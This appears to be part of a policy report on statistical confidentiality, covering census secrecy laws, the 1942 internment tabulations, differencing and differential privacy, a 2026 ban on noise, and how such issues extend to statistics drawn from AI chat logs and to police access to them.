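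Section 9 violated that condition, and the court voided its first three paragraphs. It found that using census answers to correct the registers combined two generally incompatible purposes. Registration offices had to pass data on to other authorities, so citizens could not foresee which officials would receive their census answers or why. The court said the ban on measures against individuals did not solve this, because it neither restored people's lost protection nor removed the threat to the statistics. American law has relied partly on a similar ban since 1929.

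The second and third paragraphs let statistical offices send individual records, without names, to ministries and local governments. The judges thought that removing names from the records sent to ministries gave little protection, because the remaining details made it easy to identify people. They also objected that the law did not make clear whether the recipients could use the records for administration. They upheld the fourth paragraph, which let records without names or addresses be transferred for scientific research, because researchers are generally not interested in the individual.

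The judges accepted the census questions but required stronger procedures. Officials had to store names, addresses and identification numbers apart from the answers and delete them as soon as possible. Data protection officers had to be able to supervise this work. Census takers could not work close to their own homes, to keep them from learning their neighbors' affairs, and the government had to tell people their rights in writing. If one office sent identifiable records to another, the recipient could use them only for statistics and had to protect them as strictly as the sender did.

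Under the judgment, a law could still let the government collect data for both statistics and administration if it required clear notice of this, limited the administrative uses to specified purposes and protected people against incriminating themselves. But the government could not collect data for administration under a promise of statistical secrecy.

The German government held a modified census in 1987. The court's ruling was in one respect harder to override than American law, because an ordinary majority in parliament could not undo it. Amending the German constitution takes two-thirds of both chambers, and the principle of human dignity cannot be amended at all. The case also shows the benefit of an early challenge, because the complainants did not have to wait for a data transfer to harm them, and the court acted before officials had collected any answers.

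### The British gateways

Britain protects its census through section 39 of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007*, which replaced older census secrecy rules in England and Wales. The section forbids the Statistics Board, which oversees the Office for National Statistics (ONS), and anyone who receives data from the board from disclosing information that identifies a person or company. Information counts as identifying if a reader could deduce the identity by combining it with other published material. Offenders face up to two years in prison.

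The exceptions are much wider than the American ones. The ban does not apply to a disclosure that:

- another law requires or permits;
- a court orders;
- serves a criminal investigation or criminal proceedings, "whether or not in the United Kingdom";
- has the consent of the person concerned;
- goes to an approved researcher.

There are also technical exceptions, such as one for information that is already lawfully public. The criminal exception does not require a serious offense, a judge's approval or notice to the person. It permits disclosure but does not require it, so the board may refuse a police officer's request or agree to it without committing an offense under section 39.

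Section 39 of the Act originally had a separate exception for the intelligence services. Parliament repealed it in 2008 and replaced it with a broader provision, section 19 of the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* (2008). This lets anyone give information to the domestic security service, the foreign intelligence service or the signals intelligence agency, for any of their functions, despite any duty of confidentiality. According to the government's explanatory notes, the old exception was no longer needed. A service that obtains information for one function may use it for its others, although data protection law and the law on intercepting communications still apply.

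Before the 2011 census, Jill Leyland of the Royal Statistical Society asked the authorities about these exceptions. The ONS director general, Stephen Penneck (2010), replied in *Use of Confidential data for non-statistical purposes* that his office would never volunteer personal information for a non-statistical purpose. If anyone sought it, the national statistician would always refuse and would fight the case through every stage of appeal, in public as far as the law allowed. The office would direct applicants to administrative records instead, which would protect the statistical data but could still give investigators information about the person.

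Penneck wrote that the exemptions allowed disclosure when a court ordered it, for a limited number of purposes. *Census confidentiality robustly defended*, a commentary by Straight Statistics, a group that monitored official figures, objected that this was not what the Act said. The objection is correct on the text of section 39, which lists a court order as one exception among several, and the others apply without it. The office refused to hand over records without an order as a matter of policy, and Chris Pounder, a data protection specialist, asked in Information Age what would happen "when the board members change".

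Two people challenged the arrangement in the High Court in 2012. One had completed his census form and feared the board might send his details abroad over a minor offense. The other, a refugee from Afghanistan, had refused to complete his because he thought the Afghan authorities might obtain it. They argued that the criminal exception set no conditions for disclosure, gave people no chance to object and put no limits on how foreign police used the data.

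Mr Justice Beatson dismissed the claims. He held that section 39 had to be read with the Human Rights Act, the Data Protection Act and the board's policy, which together gave enough protection. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The scope of the right to respect for private or family life* reports that he called the policy of refusing disclosure unless a court compels it an important additional safeguard. He did not think notice was always necessary, since it might endanger an investigation.

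The case also produced the best public evidence of how the board had handled requests for data in criminal cases. According to Panopticon's *Disclosure of census data*, a barrister's note on the judgment, the board had refused every request from police forces and criminal defendants, and had released data under the criminal exception only when a court ordered it to. Some identifiable records had therefore lawfully left the statistics office, though the note does not give the number of orders or name the cases.

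The policy has therefore provided much of the protection that section 9 of the American statute provides. It is less fragile than Pounder feared, because a board that abandoned it would remove one of the grounds on which the High Court found the scheme lawful, and would invite another challenge. But the policy cannot defeat a court order, as Title 13 has done in civil suits. It also leaves open whether an intelligence service could obtain data in secret, in which case openness "to the extent permitted under the law" might mean very little.

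### Consent only, and a bar on evidence

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 223/2009* (2009) sets a stricter rule for European statistics. Article 20, as it appears in *Chapter V Statistical Confidentiality* (2020), requires national offices to use confidential data only for statistical purposes unless the person or firm has unambiguously agreed to another use. It has no exception for the police or the intelligence services. Unlike the United Nations principles, an EU regulation binds national authorities directly. But the rule covers only data that an office obtained exclusively for European statistics, so a tax record may have weaker protection in the tax office's own files.

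Lawmakers have amended the regulation twice, in 2015 and in November 2024. The 2015 changes mainly strengthened the independence of statistical offices and their access to administrative data, according to Statistics Poland's *Amendment of Regulation (EC) No 223/2009 on European statistics* (2026).

Section 18 of Canada's Statistics Act makes a return privileged and bars its use as evidence in any proceedings, except a prosecution under the Act itself. This also covers the respondent's own copy. Courts cannot order sworn employees to produce a return or testify about it. India's Census Act of 1948 similarly keeps census entries out of evidence, except in prosecutions for census offenses. A bar on evidence would not stop an investigator from using a leaked return as a lead, so Canada also forbids staff to disclose returns. The chief statistician may still authorize the release of certain records,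 such as lists of businesses.

The table sets these arrangements side by side.

| Country | Rule | Exceptions | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1940–45 | Population register for administration and statistics | Officials could look up individuals as part of their work | Occupiers used it to find Jews and Roma, but no statistical promise covered it |
| Germany, 1939 | Promise to use census cards only for statistics | None announced | Officials sent cards to registration offices and the Genealogical Office |
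| West Germany, from 1983 | Constitutional ban on administrative use of identifiable census data | Statistical use under equal protection; research without names or addresses | The court voided the planned transfers before the census |
| United Kingdom | Section 39 ban on disclosure | Court orders, criminal investigations, intelligence services, consent, approved researchers | Lawful releases under court orders by 2012 |
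| European Union | Statistical use only | Unambiguous consent | No well-known case |
| Canada | Ban on disclosure and on use as evidence | Prosecutions under the Act; certain authorized releases | No well-known case |

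## Can statistics that name nobody still harm the people counted?

The laws compared so far protect records that identify someone. Once a statistical office has turned those records into counts, it can usually give the counts to anyone, including the police. Most counts harm nobody, but soldiers or immigration officers can use a block-by-block count of a minority to decide where to start going door to door.

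For this reason Seltzer and Anderson put a category they call mesodata between microdata and ordinary large tables. Mesodata are tabulations for areas small enough that officials can use the figures in field operations. How small the areas must be depends on the place and the purpose. A total for one village may be enough to plan a roundup, but in a large city officials would need totals by neighborhood or block.

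### The 1942 tables

According to Okamura, the census director, J. C. Capt, sent the State Department unpublished figures on Japanese Americans on December 17, 1941, ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Around the same time, the Census Bureau copied the punched cards that held the 1940 census answers of everyone it had classed as Japanese. The separate set of cards let clerks produce new tables quickly.

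In February 1942, President Roosevelt signed the order that led to the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. On February 27 the census statistician Calvert Dedrick arrived at the army's headquarters in San Francisco, and the bureau began preparing special tabulations for the army from the copied cards. Some tabulations covered single city blocks. Tom Clark, then a Justice Department official on the coast and later the author of the Supreme Court's St. Regis decision, recalled that a census official had shown him exactly how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. In its report on the removal, the War Department called the 1940 census its most important single source of information beforehand, and it based its general plan on the special tabulations.

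The Second War Powers Act overrode the 1929 ban on using census answers to people's detriment, but most of the planning took place before then, in late February and early March. The wartime suspension of census secrecy therefore cannot explain these tables. Okamura argued that the bureau and the army had broken the ban on a massive scale, since the government imprisoned more than 120,000 people.

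Vincent Barabba, the census director in 1980, replied that Congress had put the ban in the same section that let the director send copies of individual returns to governors and courts. He read it as a warning to those recipients and saw no basis for applying it to totals that identified nobody. Okamura answered that no court had adopted this reading. He also pointed out that the army had received the figures before the bureau published them, when no outsider should have had them. The bureau published the volumes in 1943, but the removal was about 80 percent complete by July 1942.

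Barabba's account of the ban's origins is plausible, but Congress did not limit the wording to identifiable information. His account fits less well with the ban Congress later wrote into section 8 of Title 13, because that section also authorizes special tabulations. Okamura wanted Congress to settle the matter by forbidding the bureau to give other agencies any unpublished information, including totals, when it knew they would use it against the people counted.

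### Arab ancestry by ZIP code

In August 2002 the Census Bureau gave the US Customs Service a table of cities with at least 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 or more had reported Arab ancestry in the 2000 census. In December 2003 it sent the customs agency, by then part of the new Department of Homeland Security, a table of more than a thousand pages. This table gave figures by ZIP code for nine groups, including Egyptians, Iraqis, Palestinians and Syrians.

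The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, obtained the tables and related emails in July 2004 through a freedom of information request. EPIC's *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census* reproduces a customs official's reply to a census analyst who asked how the agency was using the data. The official said the purpose was to decide which languages to use on airport signs about declaring currency. EPIC found no indication that the department had asked for similar figures on any other ethnic group.

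El-Badry and Swanson (2007), in *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States*, asked why anyone choosing airport signs would need data by ZIP code or for cities without airports. They added that, according to the same census, 98 percent of Arab Americans spoke English fluently. Anderson and Seltzer called the airport sign explanation "patently absurd" and said the real purpose was unknown.

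The bureau said it had broken no law and revealed nothing new. Its director, Louis Kincannon, said that a junior customs employee could not work the bureau's public website and had asked a junior census employee for help. El-Badry and Swanson accepted that the customs employee could have made the tables from the website. That weakens the complaint about these tables, but it also means that anyone planning to target a neighborhood could make similar ones without asking the bureau. The deputy director, Hermann Habermann, said the bureau had no authority to decide which organization got which information, according to Privacy International's *US census data on Arab-Americans given to Department of Homeland Security*.

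Within months the bureau was making such decisions. El-Badry and Swanson wrote that it had promised to stop preparing tables on ethnic groups and other sensitive populations for law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The new rule was weaker. American City & County's *Census Bureau Adopts Policy On Sensitive Data Release* reports that it required a senior official to approve such requests in advance. The bureau counted children, noncitizens, prisoners, the poor and small minorities among the sensitive populations. Before the rule, it had reviewed requests for special tables only when the customer paid, and most government agencies did not pay, so a company's request got more scrutiny than one from the police. The bureau now publishes a list of special tabulations and who requested them, according to its *Requesting a Special Tabulation*.

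Kenneth Prewitt, Kincannon's predecessor, thought the bureau should have refused the customs request, but he rejected the critics' main reason. He argued in *Statistics in the National Interest* that policies guided by statistics always help some groups more than others, so an office that withheld every table that might hurt a group would soon publish very little. His own test was whether a release would make people less willing to answer the census. He had applied it in 2000, when he apologized for the bureau's part in the internment against the advice of senior staff. He feared that publicity about 1942 would reduce the number of forms people mailed back.

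Prewitt's test has a gap, because people can only withdraw their cooperation over a release they know about. The bureau did not acknowledge the customs tables until EPIC had exposed them. Anderson and Seltzer proposed a different test. They agreed with Prewitt that a formula for distributing public money raises no special problem, even though some areas lose out. But they thought statisticians had a duty to prevent the use of small-area tables to single out a race or ancestry group for investigation. Applying their test would require the bureau to judge a requester's motives, and the analyst who sent the ZIP code file in December 2003 did not ask how customs was using it until the following April.

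### How two tables can expose one person

Small tables can also reveal one person's answers. In the Privacy Protection Study Commission's example, television anchorwomen could be easy to identify because there were so few of them.

An office can try to prevent this by refusing to publish very small counts, but subtraction can defeat that rule. Suppose a school district consists of a town and one farmhouse outside it, where a woman lives alone. If the statistics office publishes one table for the district and another for the town, anyone can subtract the town's figures from the district's to get hers.

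| | School district | Town | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 312 | 311 | 1 |
| Noncitizens | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Total income | $14,208,000 | $14,161,000 | $47,000 |

Every row in both tables describes at least eight people, but anyone who subtracts one table from the other learns that the woman in the farmhouse is not a citizen and earns $47,000. Statisticians call this differencing. It is hard to guard against by eye because the office would have to check each new table against every table it has already published.

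With enough tables, an attacker can do something similar for a whole country. The Census Bureau tested its own 2010 results and found that an attacker with commercial databases could reidentify more than 52 million people, about one in six, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*. The bureau had protected that census by swapping the records of some similar households between nearby areas. After the test, it adopted differential privacy for 2020.

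### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person. Take two versions of a dataset, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. Let M be a procedure that computes a statistic and adds random noise to it. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

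Changing one person's answers can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection.

For a simple count, the office can meet this condition by adding noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of b = 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, b is 2, and the published figure differs from the true one by 2 on average and by more than 5 about 8 percent of the time.

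Suppose the office publishes 11 as the district's number of noncitizens. A neighbor knows that there are exactly 8 without counting the woman in the farmhouse, and wants to know whether she is a ninth. The Laplace formula gives the likelihood of publishing 11 as (1/2b) × e^(−|11 − true count|/b), which is 0.092 if the true count is 9 and 0.056 if it is 8. The ratio is 1.65, or e^0.5, the limit the definition sets for ε = 0.5. If the neighbor thought beforehand that there was a 50 percent chance she was a noncitizen, he should now think the chance is about 62 percent. No other published figure would have justified more confidence that she is one. With ε = 2, his estimate could reach 88 percent.

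The limits multiply when several tables include the same person. Someone who lives in the town appears in both tables, so if each has ε = 0.5, the combined limit is e^1, or about 2.7. An office that wants to keep a firm promise must therefore decide in advance how much total ε to allow and how to divide it among tables. It has to weigh accuracy against risk, and it can't do that by formula. The Data Foundation's president complains in Hart (2026), *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, that census staff had long presented the choice of epsilon as a technical matter when it was a policy one.

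Differential privacy protects individuals but gives almost no protection to groups. For a group of k people, the limit on how much their data can change the probability of any published result grows to a factor of e^(kε). For 40 people at ε = 0.5, that is e^20, or nearly half a billion. If 40 Japanese American families had lived on a Los Angeles block in 1942, a published count of 38 or 42 would have been just as useful to the army. Differential privacy would have hidden whether a particular household was among them, but soldiers would still have gone to every house on the block.

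### The ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using noise in any statistical product they publish. The order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026), leaves them two methods. The preferred one is coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or grouping ages into ranges. As a last resort, they may use suppression, which means withholding figures. The Census Bureau has since classed record swapping, the method that protected the 2010 census, as noise too, so it can no longer use that either. It has also ruled out synthetic data, made-up records that imitate real ones, as the final protection for a published product.

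The department said its main objective was accuracy. Its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told Wang that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products, but did not respond when asked for examples. Noise had not affected the 2020 state totals that determine seats in Congress, but it had altered the local figures that officials use to draw voting districts. Alabama sued over that but later dropped the case.

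In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, the Census Bureau presents the order as a positive shift but acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce detail, especially for small areas and small groups. According to Hart, the Bureau's leaders told a meeting of statisticians in August that they had not changed their interpretation of Title 13 and would still withdraw any record they found to be identifiable. They also argued that users can see where an office has rounded or withheld a figure but cannot see noise. That is fair, although an office can publish how much noise it adds.

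Critics doubt that the figures will be more accurate. The Association of Public Data Users argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) that modern methods often distort figures less than rounding does. The farmhouse example slightly supports this, since rounding to the nearest ten gives an average error of 2.5, compared with 2 for the Laplace noise.

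Rounding also doesn't guarantee confidentiality. If the office rounds to the nearest five, the district's 9 and the town's 8 both become 10, and the woman's status stays hidden. But if the true counts were 13 and 12, the office would publish 15 and 10. Since the counts can differ by at most one, a reader could work out that they are 13 and 12 and that she is a noncitizen. Rounding up or down at random would remove that certainty. Hart reports that the bureau may still round this way for some products, but not for the 2030 census.

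Staff can avoid such accidents by publishing much less. John Abowd, who led the bureau's move to differential privacy, told Wang that coarsening was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically" and that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting data unusable. Even county figures may be hard to publish for places with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and Kansas has 33 such counties. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) noted that the order gave no details on implementation.

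By August, the one-year results of the American Community Survey, the bureau's main annual household survey, were delayed indefinitely, according to APDU. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had already published its June figures on foreign investment without noise. Census officials said they would not discontinue any product because of the order. They planned to issue a trial version of the 2030 census tables in 2027 and to make the annual survey comply fully by 2029. Statistics on jobs and employers will still include noise for now, because about a dozen states require it in their agreements to supply the data.

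The Georgetown center suspects that another goal of the ban is to help identify noncitizens. It quotes a complaint by the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, that nobody could determine individuals' citizenship status while the bureau used differential privacy. The quotation shows what an influential ally of the administration wanted, but the department has not given this as its reason. Noise in published tables also doesn't hide a person's answers from the bureau, which keeps the originals. The immediate risk is that outsiders could extract individual answers from new tables if the bureau tries to publish them without noise but in as much detail as now.

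### Tables made from AI conversations

AI companies already publish statistics drawn from conversation logs. Anthropic uses a system called Clio, which its researchers described in 2024. An AI model summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries into clusters. A model then describes each cluster. The system drops clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another automated check looks for remaining private details. Anthropic's researchers ran Clio on a million conversations without having staff read them. The company's later statistics on the work people do with its models left out tasks with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts.

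OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* used automated classifiers to sort messages by subject and purpose. To compare occupations, the researchers matched some accounts with outside data on employment and education, inside a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 users.

These minimums work like the census office's refusal to publish small cells, and are vulnerable to differencing in the same way. They also have a weakness that a census hardly has, because anyone can open several accounts and type whatever they like. An attacker might plant conversations resembling a target's until the cluster is large enough to appear. Anthropic's researchers reported good results from their privacy tests, but a test covers only the leaks its designers thought of. In 2025, Google researchers proposed Urania, a differentially private alternative that adds noise when it counts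 and describes clusters.

None of these methods would stop a company from producing the modern equivalent of the 1942 tables. For example, immigration officials could request the number of accounts in each ZIP code that had asked, in Spanish, what happens at a deportation hearing. A ZIP code with 340 such accounts would pass a threshold of 100, and Laplace noise with ε = 0.5 would typically change the figure by about 2. The officials would learn where to concentrate their agents without obtaining any names. Some of the people counted would be citizens who had asked for a relative or a school assignment, and the extra patrols would affect them too.

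Such a table could be more useful to an agency than the census tables were. Customs officials in 2003 had ancestry figures that were more than three years old and came from a fixed questionnaire sent to a sample of the population. A company could count last week's conversations and sort them by any subject an agency named, including abortion or a planned protest. Clio's first results already included differences between languages, such as elder care coming up in a higher share of Japanese conversations. If the company answered the same request every day, the agency might also be able to tell when a single new account had raised the subject by subtracting one day's table from the next.

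Under the Census Bureau's 2004 rules, a request like this would at least go to a senior official, and the bureau's public list would show who had made it. An AI company doesn't have to follow either rule, and a firewall that covered only identifiable logs would still let it hand over the tables.

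## Does a promise of confidentiality change what people disclose?

The case for a firewall assumes that people answer fully and truthfully only if officials cannot use the answers against them. The best historical support comes from businesses, some of which stopped reporting to the Census Bureau around 1961, when regulators were going to court to get the copies of census forms that firms had kept. But most households, unlike large firms, don't have lawyers who follow court cases. To find out whether fear affects households too, researchers have compared what people say about the census with whether they returned the form.

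### Worried people and unreturned forms

Singer, Mathiowetz and Couper (1993), in *The impact of privacy and confidentiality concerns on survey participants*, linked interviews from the summer of 1990 to records of who had mailed back a form for that year's census. People who worried about privacy or confidentiality were less likely to have returned one, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. They called the effect "not very large", and it differed between black and white respondents.

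Ten years later, Singer, Van Hoewyk and colleagues (2001) repeated the exercise in *Final Report on the 1999-2000 Surveys of Privacy Attitudes*. They interviewed 3,655 people by telephone, and the Census Bureau matched 2,182 of them to their census returns. Among people interviewed in 2000, those who believed that law enforcement agencies might misuse the census were less likely to have returned the form, as were those with stronger general worries about privacy. But attitudes explained only a small part of the difference between people who replied and those who did not. The length of the form was a clearer obstacle. Of those who received the long version, 81 percent returned it, compared with 88 percent for the short one.

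The 2000 interviews began in April, after the forms had arrived, so some people may have named a fear to justify having thrown the form away. Among those interviewed in 1999, the significant predictors were instead being unwilling to give a Social Security number and not stating one's income, which may reflect the same caution. But people who considered the census an invasion of privacy were harder to match to a return, so the analysis left out many of the wariest people, and Singer and colleagues thought it probably understated the effect.

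Few people knew what the law promised. In 2000, only 17.3 percent correctly said that other agencies could not get census records with names attached, up from 12.2 percent a year earlier. The bureau's publicity campaign probably caused much of that increase, but it did not significantly increase the share who believed the government protected the data.

The wording of the promise seems to matter little. *Effects of benefits appeals, mandatory appeals, and variations in statements of confidentiality* describes an experiment on 30,000 households in which researchers printed one of two confidentiality assurances on a census questionnaire. Completion rates did not differ significantly between the two. Telling people that the law required an answer did raise completion, even when the message appeared only on the envelope. The experiment did not test what would happen if the bureau promised nothing,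 but an older one did, which a National Research Council panel reported in *Privacy and Confidentiality as Factors in Survey Response* (1979). The Census Bureau randomly promised some households permanent confidentiality, made no mention of it to others, and told others that their answers might go to other agencies and the public. Refusals rose as the promise weakened, but only from 1.8 percent to 2.8 percent.

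By 2018 many people worried about what would happen to their census answers. The Census Bureau (2019) reported nearly 17,500 responses to a survey it had sent to 50,000 households. About 28 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that the bureau would not keep their answers confidential, according to the Council of Michigan Foundations. Among respondents born abroad, 34 percent were very or extremely concerned that their answers would be used against them, compared with 22 percent of all respondents. One member of a related focus group thought that any information the government got "goes to every single intelligence agency".

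These figures measure what people say, not what they do. In a similar 2008 survey, 86 percent said they were likely to fill out a census form, but the mail return rate in 2010 was 75.8 percent, according to Census Bureau slides titled *Key Findings for Creative Strategy* (2018). People can also worry a great deal and still reply, because the law requires it or because they want their town to get its share of federal money.

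### The citizenship question

In March 2018 the Commerce Department announced that the 2020 census would ask whether each person was a US citizen. The promise of confidentiality would stay the same, but the form would ask for a fact that could lead to someone's deportation if the promise failed.

Earlier experiments showed that a sensitive question can lower response. In the early 1990s, researchers found that asking for a Social Security number lowered mail response by 3.4 percentage points, and by 6.2 points in areas where response was already low. Losses were smaller in a test during the 2000 census, between 2 and 3 points.

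*Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census* (Brown, Heggeness and colleagues, 2019) used households that had received two official forms in 2010, because there was no time to run an experiment. The census did not ask about citizenship, but the American Community Survey did. Response to the survey was lower for everyone, partly because it is much longer. The researchers treated the extra drop of 8.0 points among households that might include a noncitizen as the effect of the question. Such households made up 28.1 percent of the total, so the predicted national fall in response was about 2.2 points.

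They also found evidence that people conceal the truth on forms they do return. When government records listed a household member as a noncitizen, respondents often skipped the citizenship question or answered that the person was a citizen. Some of those who answered "citizen" were probably right, because the records can miss recent naturalizations. *Asking About Citizenship on the U.S. Census*, by Baum, Dietrich and colleagues, found in an experiment with 9,035 people that those who saw a citizenship question skipped more questions overall and were less likely to report that anyone in their household was Hispanic.

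In the summer of 2019 the Census Bureau ran a randomized trial, sending test forms to 480,000 addresses, half with the citizenship question and half without. The *2019 Census Test Report* gives response rates of 51.5 percent with the question and 52.0 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Response was significantly lower with the question in some places, such as neighborhoods where more than 49.1 percent of residents were Hispanic.

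Neighborhood averages can hide what happens in a small group of households. Brown and Heggeness (2024), in *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response*, linked the trial's addresses to tax, benefit and Social Security files, which let them describe households that had never replied. They looked separately at households where someone had an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number, which the tax authorities issue to people who must pay tax but cannot get a Social Security number. Many of these people have no legal status. Without the citizenship question, 27.5 percent of these households responded, and the question cut that rate by about a ninth, or 3 percentage points.

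| Evidence | Group | Fall in response |
|---|---|---|
| Kissam and colleagues' 2019 survey of Mexican immigrants' intentions | Undocumented immigrants | 55 points |
| Brown and colleagues, comparing two 2010 forms | Households that may include a noncitizen | 8.0 points |
| Census Bureau trial | All households | 0.5 points, not significant |
| Brown and Heggeness, same trial linked to records | Households with a taxpayer number holder | About 3 points |

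The forecast based on intentions was many times larger than any effect the trial measured. Brown and Heggeness suspect that people predict their own behavior poorly a year or two ahead. The trial may also have understated the effect, because it received little news coverage and the government dropped the question while the test was still under way. Some frightened households may already have been ignoring every official form.

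The question also made responses less complete. The number of people who abandoned the online form partway rose by 53.6 percent, though from a very low level, and households with immigrants were more likely to leave someone off the form. Census staff can visit an address that does not reply, but they have no easy way to find someone left off a returned form.

The bureau promised both halves of the sample the same confidentiality, so the trial showed only how people react when asked for a more dangerous fact under that promise. Past breaches are weak evidence of the promise's effect, because the public usually did not know about them.

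### Immigrant households since 2025

In 2025 the government stepped up immigration enforcement and pooled federal records, creating something close to a public breach of trust, although no one has shown that census answers were involved. In the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 households used to calculate the unemployment rate, the immigrant population aged 16 and over fell by 1.86 million between January and November.

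Economists disagree about how many of these people left the country and how many stopped answering. The St. Louis Fed's *What Is Affecting the CPS Data* (2025) attributes most of the fall to people who stayed but became wary of government surveys. The number of respondents fell by 6.2 percent among the US-born, 5.6 percent among naturalized citizens, and 16.6 percent among immigrants who had not become citizens. Based on how many jobs employers had added, the paper estimates that between 123,000 and 627,000 immigrants could have left.

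Camarota and Zeigler (2025) argue in *Why the Decline in the Foreign-Born in the Monthly Household Survey* that most or all of the measured decline in the foreign-born population is real. They work at the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favors less immigration. They found no sudden drop in the survey's overall response rate through August, and no increase in the share of people who skipped questions about birthplace or citizenship. They also point out that payroll figures omit immigrants paid in cash, which weakens estimates based on jobs.

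Their first two points are weaker than they look. People who refuse the whole survey are not counted as skipping individual questions. Noncitizens made up only about 7 percent of respondents in January, so losing an extra 10 percent of them would lower the total number of respondents by less than 1 percent. In Camarota and Zeigler's own notes, the July response rate was 0.6 percent below its earlier trend, about the drop one would expect from such a loss.

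The St. Louis estimate has problems too. It depends on an assumption about how fast the US-born population grew, and its last month, November, came just after a government shutdown. Miller and Pitts (2026), in *More Than Missing Data*, found that households new to the survey have replied at persistently lower rates since the shutdown. That could explain part of the November figure, though not why noncitizens dropped out so much faster than others. Even if the estimate is right, some immigrants may have been afraid to open the door to a stranger from the government, whatever they believed about confidentiality.

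Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* cites an estimate that bias may not appear until response falls below 30 percent. That estimate is most reassuring when the people who refuse resemble those who reply. In this case, refusals probably depended on what the survey was trying to measure. Its weights must add up to a fixed national total, so when immigrants disappeared from the sample, the estimated US-born population rose by 3.8 million, almost four times the growth that the Congressional Budget Office had projected. The published figures also showed a boom in jobs for US-born workers that probably never happened.

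A better test might have come from the 2026 census trial in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and Huntsville, Alabama, which used a long questionnaire with a citizenship question. Residents complained online that the questions were intrusive, but many meant the ones about mortgages and health. Schneider asked the Census Bureau for the response rates and got no reply (*Confusion and suspicion over 2026 census test questions in South Carolina city*, 2026).

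### What people tell a chatbot

People have a stronger reason to be candid with a chatbot than on a census form, because a vague question gets a vague answer. But withholding from a chatbot is much harder to detect. When a household ignores the census, the bureau still has its address and can count it as missing. If a woman decides not to ask a chatbot whether an old arrest warrant will come up at a traffic stop, her decision leaves no record.

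People can be more open with a machine than with a human being. In *It's only a computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), 239 adults answered personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some that a computer controlled the character and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosure, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. This suggests that some of the candor people show chatbots depends on thinking that nobody is listening, and they might lose it if they expected a detective to read the log. However, the participants risked embarrassment, not anything as serious as prosecution.

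Many users may not think about confidentiality promises at all. The 19 chatbot users interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) described trading privacy for usefulness and convenience, and often misunderstood how the systems handled their data. If such misunderstandings are common, people may be telling chatbots more than they would if they knew the rules. Most Americans in 2000 similarly did not know what protected their census answers.

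When surveillance becomes news, some people change what they look up. In June 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the US government was collecting data from large internet companies. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tracked Google searches for 282 terms that volunteers had rated for sensitivity. After the revelations, searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found an abrupt drop in views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, followed by a lasting change in the trend.

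These studies measured behavior, which makes them stronger evidence than surveys of intentions. One weakness is that the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably led many people to read about terrorism, and their interest would have faded by the summer anyway. The studies also didn't show whether the people who stayed away were curious students or people planning attacks, although with subjects this popular the students must have far outnumbered the others.

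An experiment on immigrants comes closer to testing a firewall, because it varied what people were told about cooperation between two institutions. In *The Impact of Interior Immigration Enforcement on the Lives of Undocumented Immigrants*, researchers surveyed 594 undocumented people and told some of them that local police were working with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Those people said they would be less likely to report crimes, including crimes against themselves. These were again stated intentions, and the citizenship forecasts show that such answers can greatly overstate the actual effect.

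None of these studies observed what people type to a chatbot when they expect the police, an employer or a court to read it. Together they make it likely that some people would withhold information, especially those with the most to lose, but they give no basis for estimating how much. They also suggest that a new law protecting chat logs would at first have little effect on what users disclose, unless users heard about the law and believed it.

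If users hold back, the statistics that AI companies publish from conversation logs will undercount the subjects people are most afraid to raise. The weighting problem in the labor survey would be worse here, because there is no census of the questions people wanted to ask. Some withholding would do no harm, such as a burglar deciding not to ask for advice.

The users who lose most are those who need help with something that could also be used against them. The roofer with undeclared weekend earnings might leave out the bank statement, or pretend to be asking for a friend with a much smaller sum. The chatbot could then give him advice that is wrong for his situation. If he had described it accurately, he might have learned how to correct his tax returns before an investigation, and the tax office would have received the tax he owed.

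## How can police and intelligence agencies obtain AI conversation logs today?

The roofer who leaves his bank statement out of a chatbot conversation worries that a tax investigator will read it. In the United States, the investigator would usually need a search warrant to get the conversation from the AI company, but could get the roofer's name and payment method by meeting a much lower legal standard. Federal law provides several ways to obtain a company's records, and officials must show different things for each.

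| Route | Who approves it | What officials must show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency | That the records are relevant to an investigation | Name, email address, payment details, session times |
| Court order | A judge | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal investigation | More detailed account records |
| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime | Prompts, answers and uploaded files |
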